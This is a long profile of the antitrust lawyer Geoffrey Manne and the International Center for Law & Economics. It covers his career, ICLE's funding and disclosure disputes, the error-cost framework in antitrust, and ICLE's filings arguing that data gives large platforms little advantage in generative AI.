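# Geoffrey Manne: his career, the International Center for Law & Economics, and its work on AI policy

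## Legal training, teaching and Microsoft, to 2009

Geoffrey A. Manne is an American lawyer and former law professor. In 2009 he founded the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre in Portland, Oregon, and he is now its president. He writes mostly about antitrust, the law against cartels, monopolisation and mergers that harm competition. People who follow AI policy encounter his work because antitrust questions now involve AI companies. His posts on the group blog Truth on the Market, collected on his page *The Archives*, include a 2026 piece on large technology firms absorbing whole AI start-up teams and another on a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity over an AI agent, a system that browses the web on a user's behalf. He came to these subjects as an antitrust lawyer who thought that courts often misread business, a view he had published in 2005.

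### Law and economics, and antitrust

Law and economics uses economics to study legal rules. Its practitioners ask how people and firms will respond to a rule, and whether the result makes society better off. Sunstein's *On Richard Posner* (2026) gives the example of rent control. Practitioners ask what the law does once it is in force, whereas an earlier generation of lawyers often asked which values it embodied. Sunstein credits Richard Posner with teaching lawyers to think this way. He was writing two days after Posner, a former colleague, died on 10 November 2026, so he may have drawn the contrast with earlier scholars slightly too sharply. Posner joined the Chicago faculty in 1969, wrote the field's seminal casebook in 1973 and spent 36 years as a federal appeals judge, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Mourns the Passing of Richard A. Posner* (2026).

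The field also needed an organiser, and Henry Manne filled that role. *Pareto in the Pines* (Gindis and Medema, 2026) traces its spread through American law schools to a summer school in economics for law professors that he started in 1971. The paper also credits law schools' existing demand for social science and the failure of the rival law and society movement, which drew on sociology, to establish itself there. Henry Manne founded the Law & Economics Center at the University of Miami in 1974 and was dean of George Mason University's law school from 1986 to 1997. He was Geoffrey's father. The law school's memorial programme, *A celebration of an extraordinary life with a lasting legacy* (2015), lists Geoffrey among the surviving children and Geoffrey A. Manne among the speakers, and a remembrance on Econlib (2015) offers condolences to "his son Geoffrey".

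American antitrust law rests on a few short, broad statutes. Lambert (2015) explains in *Respecting the Limits of Antitrust*, a Heritage Foundation report, that they deal with two breakdowns of competition, a single dominant seller and nominal rivals who agree not to compete. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade" and forbids monopolising a market or trying to. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Read literally, the ban on agreements in restraint of trade would outlaw nearly all commerce, since every contract restrains somebody. Judges therefore have to decide which restraints do harm, and over the past half-century they have turned mainly to economics to do so. Some scholars object that the law should also protect small businesses, or consumer choice for its own sake.

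### Chicago, practice and Lewis & Clark

Manne earned a bachelor's degree in 1993 and a law degree in 1997, both at the University of Chicago. According to ICANNWiki's *Geoffrey Manne*, he worked as Posner's research assistant from September 1995 to May 1997, while he was a law student. Their families also knew each other. Manne's post "Remembering Dick Posner" opens with his mother asking Posner's wife, Charlene, whether the couple would be going to a conference in Tokyo.

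From August 1997 to July 1998 he clerked for Judge Morris S. Arnold of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. He then held fellowships at the University of Virginia School of Law (1998 to 1999) and at Chicago (1999 to 2000), where he was also a lecturer. He practised antitrust and appellate law at Latham & Watkins from September 2000 to April 2003. IE University's *Geoffrey A. Manne* places him in the firm's global competition group in Washington.

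At some point he also worked for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. His biographies mention only that he was "once (very briefly) employed by the FTC", with no date or job title.

In July 2003 he became a tenure-track assistant professor at Lewis & Clark Law School in Portland. His courses included law and economics, corporations and international economic regulation. While there, he helped launch Truth on the Market in January 2006.

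### *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics*

In *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics* (2005), Manne and E. Marcellus Williamson argue that a company's own papers prove much less about whether it has broken antitrust law than courts and regulators suppose. Williamson was a partner in the Washington office of Latham & Watkins, Manne's old firm. A "hot doc" is an incriminating document that lawyers hope to find in a company's files, such as a memo in which an executive promises to crush a rival. The search is expensive. In a 2005 merger case, Blockbuster answered an FTC request with the equivalent of 1,900 boxes of documents. Manne and Williamson want courts to exclude much of this material.

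They start from the point that antitrust law condemns conduct for its effects. A price cut looks the same whether it is ordinary competition or an attempt to drive out a rival and then overcharge. Only the economic consequences distinguish the two, and the manager who writes the memo seldom measures them. They draw on the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that markets select firms much as nature selects organisms. Firms try things, the profitable ones survive, and their managers need not understand why. A company whose executives talk constantly of domination may simply be good at making cheap products. A company also sees only its own books and public information, whereas an agency can demand figures on prices, costs and capacity from the whole industry.

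Manne and Williamson then discuss the kinds of document that cause trouble, beginning with accounts. High profits in a company's books may not indicate monopoly, because accountants record what an asset cost, less depreciation, and not what it is worth today. They also have to split shared costs between products, and there is no economically correct way to do so. Suppose a factory costs $10 million a year to run and makes two products, each bringing in $9 million. If accountants charge $8 million of the cost to the first product and $2 million to the second, the profits are $1 million and $7 million. If they reverse the split, the apparent monopoly profit moves to the other product, though the factory's total costs and sales are the same. In the 1970s the FTC nevertheless collected such figures from 450 companies, sorted into 267 lines of business, partly to look for monopoly power.

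The longest part of the article concerns the word "market". Antitrust cases often depend on how the market is defined, because a firm with $40 million in sales has 40% of a $100 million market but only 8% of a $500 million one. Under the federal merger guidelines of 1992, the agencies asked whether a single firm that controlled every sale of the product could profitably impose a small but lasting price increase. If so many buyers would switch to something else that the increase would be unprofitable, the proposed market was too narrow and had to be widened to include the substitutes.

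Sales departments use the word differently. To them, a "market" may be a region, a brand, a type of customer or a corporate division. The Supreme Court added to the confusion in *Brown Shoe* (1962), when it listed "industry or public recognition" among the signs of a distinct submarket and so gave lawyers a reason to quote business plans. Manne and Williamson describe how courts went on to use such documents. In *FTC v. Cardinal Health* (1998), drug wholesalers defending two mergers said that they also competed with other ways of distributing drugs. The judge pointed to the companies' own pie charts, which showed only wholesalers, accepted the narrow market and stopped the mergers. In a 1991 case about condoms, a court put different sales channels into different markets, partly because manufacturers tracked retail sales separately in their plans. Other judges have been warier of such evidence.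 One held in 1986 that a company's reference to a "market" need not mean a market under the Sherman Act.

Intent is formally an element only of attempted monopolisation, but aggressive memos carry weight in other cases too. Manne and Williamson reply that every competitor means to beat its rivals, so a court learns nothing from a memo expressing that aim. They add Posner's point that whether such a memo exists depends on luck and on how well lawyers have coached the executives. A rule that relies on memos will therefore catch only firms whose executives write carelessly. It is also one-sided, because courts use bad intent to condemn a firm but do not accept good intent as a defence.

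Manne and Williamson's argument rests on the view that a court does more harm by punishing a firm for competing hard than by letting a guilty firm go. The first mistake will make other firms hesitate to cut their prices, while new competitors may in time undo the harm from the second. Antitrust scholars generally trace this reasoning, known as the error-cost framework, to "The Limits of Antitrust", a 1984 article by Frank Easterbrook, later a federal judge. Manne and Williamson cite the article.

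The article's opponents have a reasonable case. Marina Lao argued that no one is likely to know the probable effects of a practice better than the firm engaged in it. Spencer Weber Waller pointed out that sophisticated companies spend too much on strategic planning for anyone to dismiss the results. Thomas Piraino argued that judges should stick to weighing motives and credibility, which they do every day, because they are poor economists. Manne and Williamson answer that firms forecast badly, and that even a perfect reading of a firm's motive would not reveal a practice's effect, because the two can differ in a complex economy.

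That answer works well against boasts but less well against planning documents. A company that checks one rival's prices every week and matches them has recorded who constrains it, whatever terms it uses. In *FTC v. Staples* (1997), for example, a case about a merger of office-supply chains, the court relied mainly on pricing data, which showed that the superstores charged less where they faced each other. This unusually good economic evidence confirmed the companies' documents, which treated only other superstores as competition.

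Manne and Williamson concede that documents can supply data and a basic picture of an industry, and that such evidence can sometimes be relevant. These concessions fit poorly with their call to exclude so much of it. They rely on a series of court opinions, which establish that business language can mislead but not how often it does. They do not count how often documents led a judge to the wrong result, or use price data to show that the *Cardinal Health* court defined the market wrongly.

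On 5 November 2009, Manne sent the article to the FTC and the Justice Department, which were reviewing their merger guidelines. In the covering letter, which he wrote alone, Manne (2009), in *HMG Review Project*, called intent evidence a "one-way ratchet" and asked the agencies to say outright that market shares are not enough to show harm. He also wanted them to count firms that could easily switch production into a market. He wrote that overlooking such firms was a particular problem in "fast-shifting, innovative industries", where the most serious competition comes from unforeseen entrants and products.

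### Microsoft and LECG

In May 2006 Manne, an antitrust professor, joined Microsoft's legal department, where he ran a programme of outreach to academics in law and economics. The International Center for Law & Economics (2022), in two biographies filed with the House of Representatives, describes the work as "academic engagement" in one and "academic outreach" in the other. IE University gives his title as Academic Relations Director for Law & Economics, while ICANNWiki has "manager" in place of "director". None of these accounts mentions him defending Microsoft in court or setting its position on competition law, and none names a project or an event that he ran. Microsoft had lost much of a landmark monopolisation case on appeal in 2001, so it had an obvious interest in what antitrust scholars thought, but the biographies don't state whether that was the reason for the programme.

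His biographies also differ on when he stopped being a professor. The short biography filed with the House says he taught from 2003 to 2006 and then "decamped" to Microsoft. The long one, in the same document, says he took leave from teaching from 2006 to 2009. Competition Policy International's *Geoffrey Manne* also says he took leave. IE University gives 2006 as the end of his professorship in its prose and 2008 in its list of posts.

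The month-by-month dates on ICANNWiki suggest how both stories arose. They show Manne's Lewis & Clark appointment ending in June 2008 and his Microsoft job ending in October 2008. Most likely he stopped teaching in 2006, kept his post on leave for two more years and then gave it up. The year 2009 fits less well as the end of either the leave or the Microsoft job, because he joined LECG, an economics consulting firm, as director of global public policy in October 2008. The biographies that extend the leave to 2009 do not mention LECG.

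IE University lists Manne as a lecturer at Lewis & Clark Law School from 2008 to 2013. In his letter of November 2009, which he signed as executive director of ICLE, he called himself both a lecturer and a "former Assistant Professor" at Lewis & Clark. According to ICANNWiki, his directorship at LECG ended the same month, though he remained an affiliate of the firm until January 2011.

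## Truth on the Market and the International Center for Law & Economics

Manne helped launch the blog Truth on the Market while he was teaching at Lewis & Clark. It continued after he left that job and now publishes work by ICLE's scholars. The blog went online on 17 January 2006 with six writers. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi named five of them, all law professors: Thom Lambert of Missouri, Manne, Keith Sharfman of Rutgers, William Sjostrom of Northern Kentucky and Joshua Wright of George Mason. The sixth signed as "Pseudonym on the Market". The group had practised the month before as guests on Larry Ribstein's Ideoblog, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Truth On the Market Blog*.

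In the jokey opening post, *Hello World!*, Sjostrom (2006) promised commentary on law, business and economics, but also on smoking bans, football and processed cheese. He hoped Henry Manne would join as a guest blogger, and said a hedge fund would follow if the blog did well.

The name comes from securities law. Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud in buying and selling securities, and an investor who sues under it must prove that he relied on a false statement or an omission. Under the "fraud on the market" theory, courts presume that he did, because he trusted the share price and the price reflected the falsehood. The company can rebut the presumption by proving that the truth was already "on the market", meaning that the correct information had reached investors by another route and the falsehood did not distort the price. Sjostrom added that the bloggers were not using the phrase in that sense,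 "at least not exclusively".

All six were junior faculty, who had been hearing that they should stay off blogs. Sjostrom replied that each of them had considered what he knew about his own faculty and about himself, and had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Pseudonym on the Market had weighed the same question, reached the opposite conclusion, and so used a pseudonym.

The blog has since narrowed its focus. Truth on the Market's *About* keeps the old joke about "metaphysical subjective truth" but now emphasises antitrust, technology regulation and industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete. Manne and two other regular writers, Dirk Auer and Kristian Stout, work mainly for ICLE, which also reprints the posts. ICLE's *Spotlight* (2026), its digest for May of that year, included a blog interview with the head of Singapore's competition authority,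 a blog post on deals made to hire a start-up's staff, ICLE's comments on a California bill, and a white paper on a Brazilian one.

### How ICLE works

According to his official biography, Manne founded ICLE in 2009, ran it as executive director for nearly a decade, and has been its president since 2018. ICLE dedicates its work to his father and to Armen Alchian, the economist whose evolutionary account of business Manne had used in *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics*. On its *About Us* page, ICLE describes itself as privately funded and independent of any university. It takes no government grants and does no "contract" research, meaning papers that a client commissions.

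ICLE had 14 employees in 2023, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces nonprofits' tax returns. Its research programmes covered competition and consumer law, privacy, finance and company governance, telecoms, intellectual property and innovation. Contractors did much of the writing. ICLE paid Mikołaj Barczentewicz $161,004, Justin Hurwitz $160,000 and Lazar Radic $128,000 that year for "content research". It also gave about $715,000 in grants, including $50,000 to the Global Antitrust Institute, and spent $343,395 on conferences.

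Around this core, ICLE has more than 80 academic affiliates, whose only duty is to engage with it occasionally. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) suggests co-writing a brief, publishing on Truth on the Market or attending an event. In return, affiliates can apply for grants and get help with research or with turning a paper into policy material. The International Center for Law & Economics (2023) offered junior scholars $1,000 awards for finished papers and $7,500 grants for new or continuing projects. In the same update, ICLE promised a choice of prizes, including Oregon whiskey and the complete works of Henry Manne, to the first, last and median affiliates to complete a survey.

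Henry Manne spread law and economics by teaching it to professors, while his son's organisation recruits professors who already practise it and brings their work to courts and regulators. When the games company Epic sued Apple, ICLE filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit on behalf of itself and 26 law and economics scholars, according to Manne's archive. That many academic signatures probably help a brief more than another think tank's name would. Manne also testifies in person, and the House biographies that differ so much on his years at Microsoft accompanied a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 19 January 2022.

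Manne has served on two advisory committees at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, appointed him to the Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee for a two-year term in April 2017, according to his Federalist Society biography. He had recently served two years on the Consumer Advisory Committee. He still teaches, as a visiting professor of antitrust law at IE University in Madrid, and is a distinguished fellow at a Northwestern University research centre.

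### One argument, from journal to legislature

Manne's case against bans on "self-preferencing" shows how ICLE develops a position. Self-preferencing is when a platform favours its own products, as when a search engine puts its own maps at the top of the results. In 2020 Manne alone wrote "Against the Vertical Discrimination Presumption" for the journal *Concurrences*. The same year he, Stout and Eric Fruits wrote a law review article attacking what they called a campaign against vertical integration (one company operating at several stages of a business).

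He then made the argument on the blog, in response to a federal bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley had proposed to restrain Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon. His posts included "How Tech Startups Could Be a Casualty of the War on Self-Preferencing" and one on objections from the American Bar Association's antitrust section.

In 2026 California's legislature took up a similar bill, SB 1074, and ICLE filed comments against it in its own name, citing both 2020 articles. The bill applies to companies worth at least $1 trillion that have 100 million monthly users in the United States. It presumes that covered conduct is unlawful unless the company proves the conduct was "narrowly tailored, nonpretextual, and reasonably necessary" to achieve some benefit for competition.

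ICLE first objects that the bill confuses harm to rivals with harm to consumers. A supermarket that gives its own brand a good shelf also pushes other brands aside, but shoppers may be better off. ICLE cites a review by Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, which found that companies' decisions to integrate are efficient in most settings. It also cites a field experiment in which Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay simulated the removal of Amazon's own-brand products and found that shoppers' gains from trade fell by 5.5%. ICLE concludes that a presumption of guilt would lead platforms to drop useful features for fear of being sued. This argument applies the error-cost framework to product design, as Manne and Williamson had applied it to price cuts.

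The evidence is stronger against a blanket presumption than in favour of the practice itself. ICLE quotes a survey by Feng Zhu that found "mixed evidence" on whether a platform hurts the businesses that depend on it when it enters their market. That is a reason to judge each case separately, as ICLE wants, but it also means that some cases may be harmful. The 5.5% figure comes from removing products from the site, whereas a ban on self-preferencing would mainly affect how Amazon displays them. The experiment's other result, that changing the products' ranking or visibility brought no offsetting gain, is more relevant to such a ban. ICLE's white paper on Brazil's digital markets bill also uses the 5.5% figure.

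The comments describe ICLE as "a nonprofit, nonpartisan research group". The text printed in *Spotlight* doesn't mention that Amazon, Google and Facebook have all given ICLE money.

### The legal entity and the money

ICLE is the trading name of a charity legally called International Policy Network US. The charity shares its older name with a free-market think tank in London. According to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, the London organisation dated from 1971 and closed in 2011, and Julian Morris co-founded it. Morris was also president of the American charity until 24 December 2018, when Manne replaced him and most of the board changed, according to tax returns collected in ProPublica's *International Policy Network*. Morris stayed on as a director. The new directors included Lambert, who co-founded the blog with Manne.

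| Year | Revenue | Spending | Manne's pay, before benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $51,000 | $51,510 | not an officer |
| 2018 | $365,579 | $103,905 | $0 |
| 2019 | $2,250,387 | $1,916,101 | $263,700 |
| 2020 | $5,826,827 | $1,977,229 | $308,960 |
| 2021 | $5,034,868 | $2,880,213 | $370,945 |
| 2022 | $4,924,834 | $3,854,121 | $370,000 |
| 2023 | $5,942,077 | $5,166,380 | $403,152 |
| 2024 | $7,365,748 | $6,071,534 | $505,000 |

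The charity paid no salaries in 2017, when ICLE was already eight years old. ICLE most likely kept its accounts elsewhere until the change of board, so these returns are of little use for its first nine years. Growth rates calculated from them across 2018, such as Intellispect's 42.8% a year, are also meaningless.

Since then ICLE has spent less than it received every year. By the end of 2024 it had net assets of $10.2 million, enough for about 20 months at that year's rate of spending, so it could lose a large donor without closing. Donations made up 96% of its 2024 revenue. ProPublica also flags "conflict of interest transactions" in the returns for 2021 to 2024. The term refers to dealings with the charity's own insiders and their families, not with donors.

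ICLE's returns give donations only as a total, so InfluenceWatch used the donors' returns instead. It lists $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021 and, in 2022, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. ICLE's totals are large enough to include these grants but can't be used to confirm them. If the figures are right, the Koch money was about 12% of ICLE's donations in 2021 and the other two grants together were under 5% in 2022, which leaves the sources of most of the donations unidentified.

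InfluenceWatch also reports that ICLE does not disclose its donors. That is true of amounts, but the disclosures page of Truth on the Market names 15 companies and trade groups that have supported ICLE:

- Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel, SpaceX and TiVo
- AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and the cable trade group NCTA
- the film studios' association (MPAA) and the National Association of Broadcasters
- MasterCard, Monsanto and the American Beverage Association

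The list is explicitly incomplete. It is also old, since it includes Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, and lists Meta as Facebook. It does not distinguish past donors from present ones. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon all had business before the FCC while Manne was advising it, but the list has no dates to show whether they were supporting ICLE at the time.

The companies' own lists are more current. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists International Policy Network among the groups that received the "most substantial contributions" from the company's American policy team. The London organisation of that name had closed long before, so the entry almost certainly refers to ICLE, though the list doesn't use that name. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* includes ICLE among the organisations that received $10,000 or more from the company's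 policy office.

Meta names ICLE as a group it worked with in 2025, but may not have given it a grant that year. Microsoft, Manne's former employer, is not on the blog's list. Microsoft's *FY24 Trade Association Memberships* does not show whether the company funds ICLE, because it covers trade associations and ICLE is a charity.

### Does the money shape the conclusions?

The most detailed accusation came in July 2017 from the Google Transparency Project, a campaign group. Its report, *Google Academics Inc*, listed 329 papers published since 2005 that it said Google had funded in some way, and reported that two-thirds of them did not disclose the funding. A section on Manne credited him with at least ten papers supporting Google's positions between 2010 and 2016. By the report's count, he disclosed Google's support in four of the ten, including "Google and the Limits of Antitrust", which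 he wrote with Wright. The other six included a 2013 paper on the weakness of the Federal Trade Commission's case against Google. If the count is right, the omission in the 2013 paper is hard to defend, because the paper was about its funder.

The campaigners also pointed to his comments in the press. Days after European regulators charged Google in April 2015, Manne told *The New York Times* that the problems in the Microsoft case would have disappeared if enforcers had "just waited a while".

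The accusation of influence is weaker than the one about disclosure. The project counted a paper as Google-funded if its author worked for a group that Google supported, so the label does not mean that Google paid for any particular paper. It also found that Google-funded antitrust papers peaked in 2012, during the commission's investigation, and treated the timing as suspicious, but antitrust scholars write about the biggest case of the day whether or not anyone pays them. *Google-Funded Speakers Dominate Policy Conferences*, from the same campaigners at the Tech Transparency Project, concedes of another group of researchers that "there is no way to know for sure" whether Google's money affected their positions.

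Google replied in *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, addressed to the project's parent organisation. It said that it requires grantees to disclose its funding, and that many of the academics on the list had criticised it. It also complained that its accusers would not name their corporate backers, the only known one being its rival Oracle (The Next Web, 2017). That complaint is fair, but it does not address the accusers' findings. Google also said that it gives grants for "discrete pieces of research", which poorly describes the general support that ICLE receives.

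Manne seems never to have published a direct reply. His standing answer is on the disclosures page of Truth on the Market, where the bloggers write that they "don't regard the disclosed relationships as 'conflicts'". They say that they formed their views over many years and that none of them has changed a view for money, though they admit this might mean only that "no one has yet offered us enough to do so". A further answer is that ICLE refuses contract research, so its scholars choose their own subjects.

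The record supports Manne on one point. He was arguing in 2005, four years before ICLE existed, that courts punish too much legitimate competition, so Google cannot have paid him as ICLE's president to adopt that opinion. But the bloggers use "conflict" to mean that someone gave in to a temptation, while the word usually means only that the temptation exists. Readers want to know about the temptation because they can't see whether anyone gave in. The page also lets each author decide which relationships to disclose and how.

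Money can also have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because a company can fund scholars who already agree with it to write more, file more comments and hire more staff. Amazon says its contributions "will help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". But it also supports Public Knowledge and the Consumer Federation of America, so its support is weak evidence that a group agrees with it.

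ICLE could not have pleased all its donors on the anti-piracy bills that Google fought and the film studios supported. But Amazon, Google and Meta have similar interests on rules for the largest platforms, and ICLE's position usually suits all three. When a federal judge ruled on remedies in the Google search case on 2 September 2025, ICLE offered reporters its scholars for comment, along with Manne's critique of the earlier finding against the company, in *ICLE Scholars Available to Discuss United States v Google Decision* (2025). To tell whether donations affect such work, one would need to compare what ICLE published before and after each donation, but neither ICLE nor the companies publish the dates and amounts.

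## How ICLE moved from digital antitrust to generative AI

Manne had argued since 2005 that antitrust authorities who step in before they understand a business tend to do more damage than those who wait. ICLE reused this argument when it started to comment on AI in 2023, and by the end of 2024 he and his colleagues had presented it to competition agencies in Britain, Canada, the United States and Japan.

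### The error-cost framework

Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, started from the fact that judges will make mistakes under any rule because they have imperfect information. He wanted the law to minimise the total cost of bad practices that escape condemnation, good practices that courts condemn or deter, and the legal system itself (quoted in Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*). Lawyers call it a false positive when a court condemns a harmless practice, and a false negative when it excuses a harmful one.

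Easterbrook thought false positives were usually the more harmful mistake, and Manne and Williamson adopted this view in 2005. As McChesney explains in *Easterbrook on Errors* (2010), even a cartel that escapes the courts is unstable, because each member gains by undercutting the others. A mistaken ban, however, may last until a later court overturns it. Murat Mungan and Joshua Wright add in *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) that Easterbrook claimed only that the prospect of monopoly profits attracts competitors, who limit the damage, not that markets correct themselves perfectly.

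Suppose that 100 firms use some practice. Ten of them each do harm worth 5, and the other 90 each do good worth 1. A ban would prevent harm of 50 but lose benefits of 90, so permitting the practice is better, even though each harmful firm does five times as much damage as a useful one does good. A ban becomes the better rule once at least 17 of the firms are harmful. With 20, for example, it would prevent harm of 100 and lose benefits of 80.

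Easterbrook argued that new competitors can reduce the harm. If they cut it from 5 to 2.5 per firm, the total harm under permission is only 50 even with 20 harmful firms, and permission becomes the better rule again.

A court could also try each firm separately. If ten of the 100 firms are harmful and the court decides nine cases in ten correctly, one harmful firm escapes, at a cost of 5, and nine useful firms lose, at a cost of 9. The total of 14 is far lower than under either blanket rule, so separate trials are better if all 100 together cost less than 36.

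Nobody knows these numbers for a real practice. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, objects that opponents of enforcement rely instead on assumptions that overstate false positives and understate false negatives, which biases a neutral tool against intervention. One reply appears in Wright's earlier *Easterbrook on False Positives* (2007), which reports Easterbrook's point, made in a speech, that error rates need not be high to do serious harm. For example, the invented court is right 90% of the time, yet half of the 18 firms it condemns are useful, because useful firms are so much more common. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that harmful firms are rare, which the two sides dispute.

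### Google, platforms and data

Manne's contribution was to apply the framework to innovation. In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, he and Wright argued that economists tend at first to explain an unfamiliar business practice as an attempt to monopolize, that courts are similarly hostile, and that a more favorable explanation almost always emerges later. If so, false positives are more likely and more harmful where firms are trying new things. The two then used the framework to oppose an antitrust case against Google.

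Google's critics doubted that new competitors would solve the problem. They said the company's store of user data gave it a lead that no newcomer could close, and one of them compared Google to Standard Oil in 2013. In a 2015 blog post, Manne and Ben Sperry replied that the useful data are usually specific to a market. Someone starting a travel site, they argued, would learn more from Kayak's records than from Google's, and Uber and Lyft had no customer data when they began competing with taxi companies that did. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) quoted the Uber and Lyft example in an argument about chatbots. The example is weak, though, because taxi companies' records were never much like Google's search logs.

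Manne and Auer made the fullest version of this argument in "Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia", published in the *George Mason Law Review* in 2021. They reviewed the empirical research and concluded that data do not bring increasing returns to scale, meaning that the advantage a firm gets from data does not keep growing as the firm gets bigger. They also argued that when a service becomes more useful as more people join it, one big network may suit users better than several small ones, so breaking up a concentrated market could leave users worse off.

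That second argument is hard to reconcile with Easterbrook's. If everyone gains from being on the same network, a newcomer with a better product will struggle to win users, and the competition that should correct a false negative may never develop. The error-cost case for leaving platforms alone therefore depends heavily on showing that such advantages are small, which is why the dispute about data mattered so much to Manne.

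### The first filing on AI

ICLE's earliest filing on AI seems to be one from 12 June 2023 about regulation in general. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had asked which rules or voluntary measures could assure outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (NTIA, 2023). In *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) answered that the agency's definition of AI covered nearly all software. Manne was one of the six authors. The names after Stout's are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show how much he wrote.

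Stout and colleagues warned against "regulatory overaggregation", meaning grouping very different things under one label and regulating them as one. They again borrowed from Easterbrook, who had said that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a law of the horse. Their model was American intellectual property law, which has separate statutes for copyright and patents. If cameras had just been invented, they wrote, a general accountability regime for them would be absurd, because the law can punish the burglar or the voyeur who uses one. They argued that new rules should wait for a new kind of harm that existing law does not reach.

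This is the same error-cost argument, applied to a broad regulation instead of a broad antitrust rule. The camera comparison works for harms that depend on what a user intends, but less well for faults that a developer accidentally builds into a model, because those affect every user regardless of intent.

### *From Data Myths to Data Reality*

In February 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT's public release, Manne and Auer published an article in the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*. They saw ChatGPT's success as a test of the theory of data network effects. Under this theory, a firm with many users collects a lot of data, uses it to improve its product, and so attracts more users, who supply more data. The writing assistant Grammarly, for example, can learn from one user's corrections how to advise others. Some economists add that a firm can carry this advantage into a neighbouring market. A search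 engine company might spot a trend in people's queries and design a product to suit it.

Regulators had already acted on the theory that data gives large companies an advantage. The European Commission let Google buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit only on condition that Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. The FTC cited Meta's data on virtual-reality users when it tried to stop the company from buying a fitness app. In Britain, the Furman report of 2019 suggested that large existing companies might be best placed to exploit AI because they held so much data. Manne and Auer point out that the report's section on the data advantage cited only two empirical studies, which contradicted each other.

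OpenAI's ChatGPT held an estimated 60% of the market, although the theory implied that Google, Meta and Amazon would lead in generative AI. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's Bard. Meta had not taken the lead either, despite having worked on chatbots for years and having perhaps the world's largest collection of real conversations. Midjourney, Dall-E and Stable Diffusion, none of them from a big platform, led in image generation.

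The comparison with Bard slightly overstates ChatGPT's lead. Manne and Auer took the April figures from a Similarweb post, although Similarweb reported in the headline that Bard had grown 187% in May. Even with that growth, Bard's audience would have been only about a quarter the size of ChatGPT's.

Manne and Auer offer several explanations. Once a firm has enough data, more adds little. Carefully chosen data can also work better than a larger collection. For example, a model trained on a few well-chosen pictures of basketballs may draw a better basketball than one trained on every public photo that includes one. Developers can also generate artificial data or use public datasets. Above all, they think engineering matters more than owning data, as when Google overtook Yahoo with far fewer users.

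Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Their example of a public dataset is GSM8K, a small collection of school mathematics problems, which is a poor guide to the huge body of text a language model must first be trained on. They also suggest that the big platforms' existing businesses were holding them back. That is plausible, but it weakens the test, because if Google was slow out of fear for its search business, its slow start does not show that its data were worth little.

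Manne and Auer also raise an objection that doesn't depend on ChatGPT. They argue that firms use data to make products better or cheaper, so calling data a barrier to entry means calling good products a barrier to entry. This is a fair reason not to punish a firm for having data, but it doesn't make entry any easier, and a regulator reviewing a merger needs to know how easy entry is.

They conclude that regulators could easily reduce competition by trying to protect it, because OpenAI was building a large lead and the platforms that regulators wanted to restrain might be the firms most able to challenge it. They also doubt the proposed remedies, citing a theoretical paper by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright for the claim that compulsory data sharing may sometimes dampen competition. But that paper finds that sharing hurts consumers when firms are evenly matched and helps them when one firm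 is far enough ahead. A market in which OpenAI had 60% and a growing lead seems closer to the case in which sharing helps.

Manne and Auer cautioned that their evidence might not last, because the market was still changing and the platforms' existing services might yet become an advantage once AI firms had to make money at scale.

### The 2024 filings

In March 2024, Manne and Auer responded to a European consultation on virtual worlds with *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. The filings on AI competition began in May, when Manne, Auer and Zuniga submitted a paper of the same title to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A week later, *AI Partnerships and Competition* (2024) made the same case on the blog Truth on the Market. Manne, Auer and colleagues then filed *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute*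 (2024) jointly with the Canadian think tank. ICLE's five-man team, including Manne and Auer, wrote to the US Justice Department in July 2024 and to the Japan Fair Trade Commission in November 2024.

| Date | Agency | What the agency raised | What ICLE added to its case on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Three deals between large technology firms and AI start-ups | The deals give the large firms no control |
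| 28 June | Competition Bureau Canada | Mergers involving suppliers of chips and cloud services, and purchases of emerging rivals | AI mergers need no special rules |
| 15 July | US Justice Department | Dominant firms' advantages in data and computing power | Free models restrain paid ones, and "AI" is not a single market |
| 21 November | Japan Fair Trade Commission | Access to chips, data and skilled staff, and collusion through AI | Nvidia faces real competition |

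Manne and his colleagues gave the agencies much the same answer on data, copying most of it from the February article, including its list of lessons. For the Justice Department, they added a point about open models, which anyone can download and build on. Susan Athey, the department's former chief antitrust economist, had said that two or three good open models might be enough to restrain the companies that charge for theirs.

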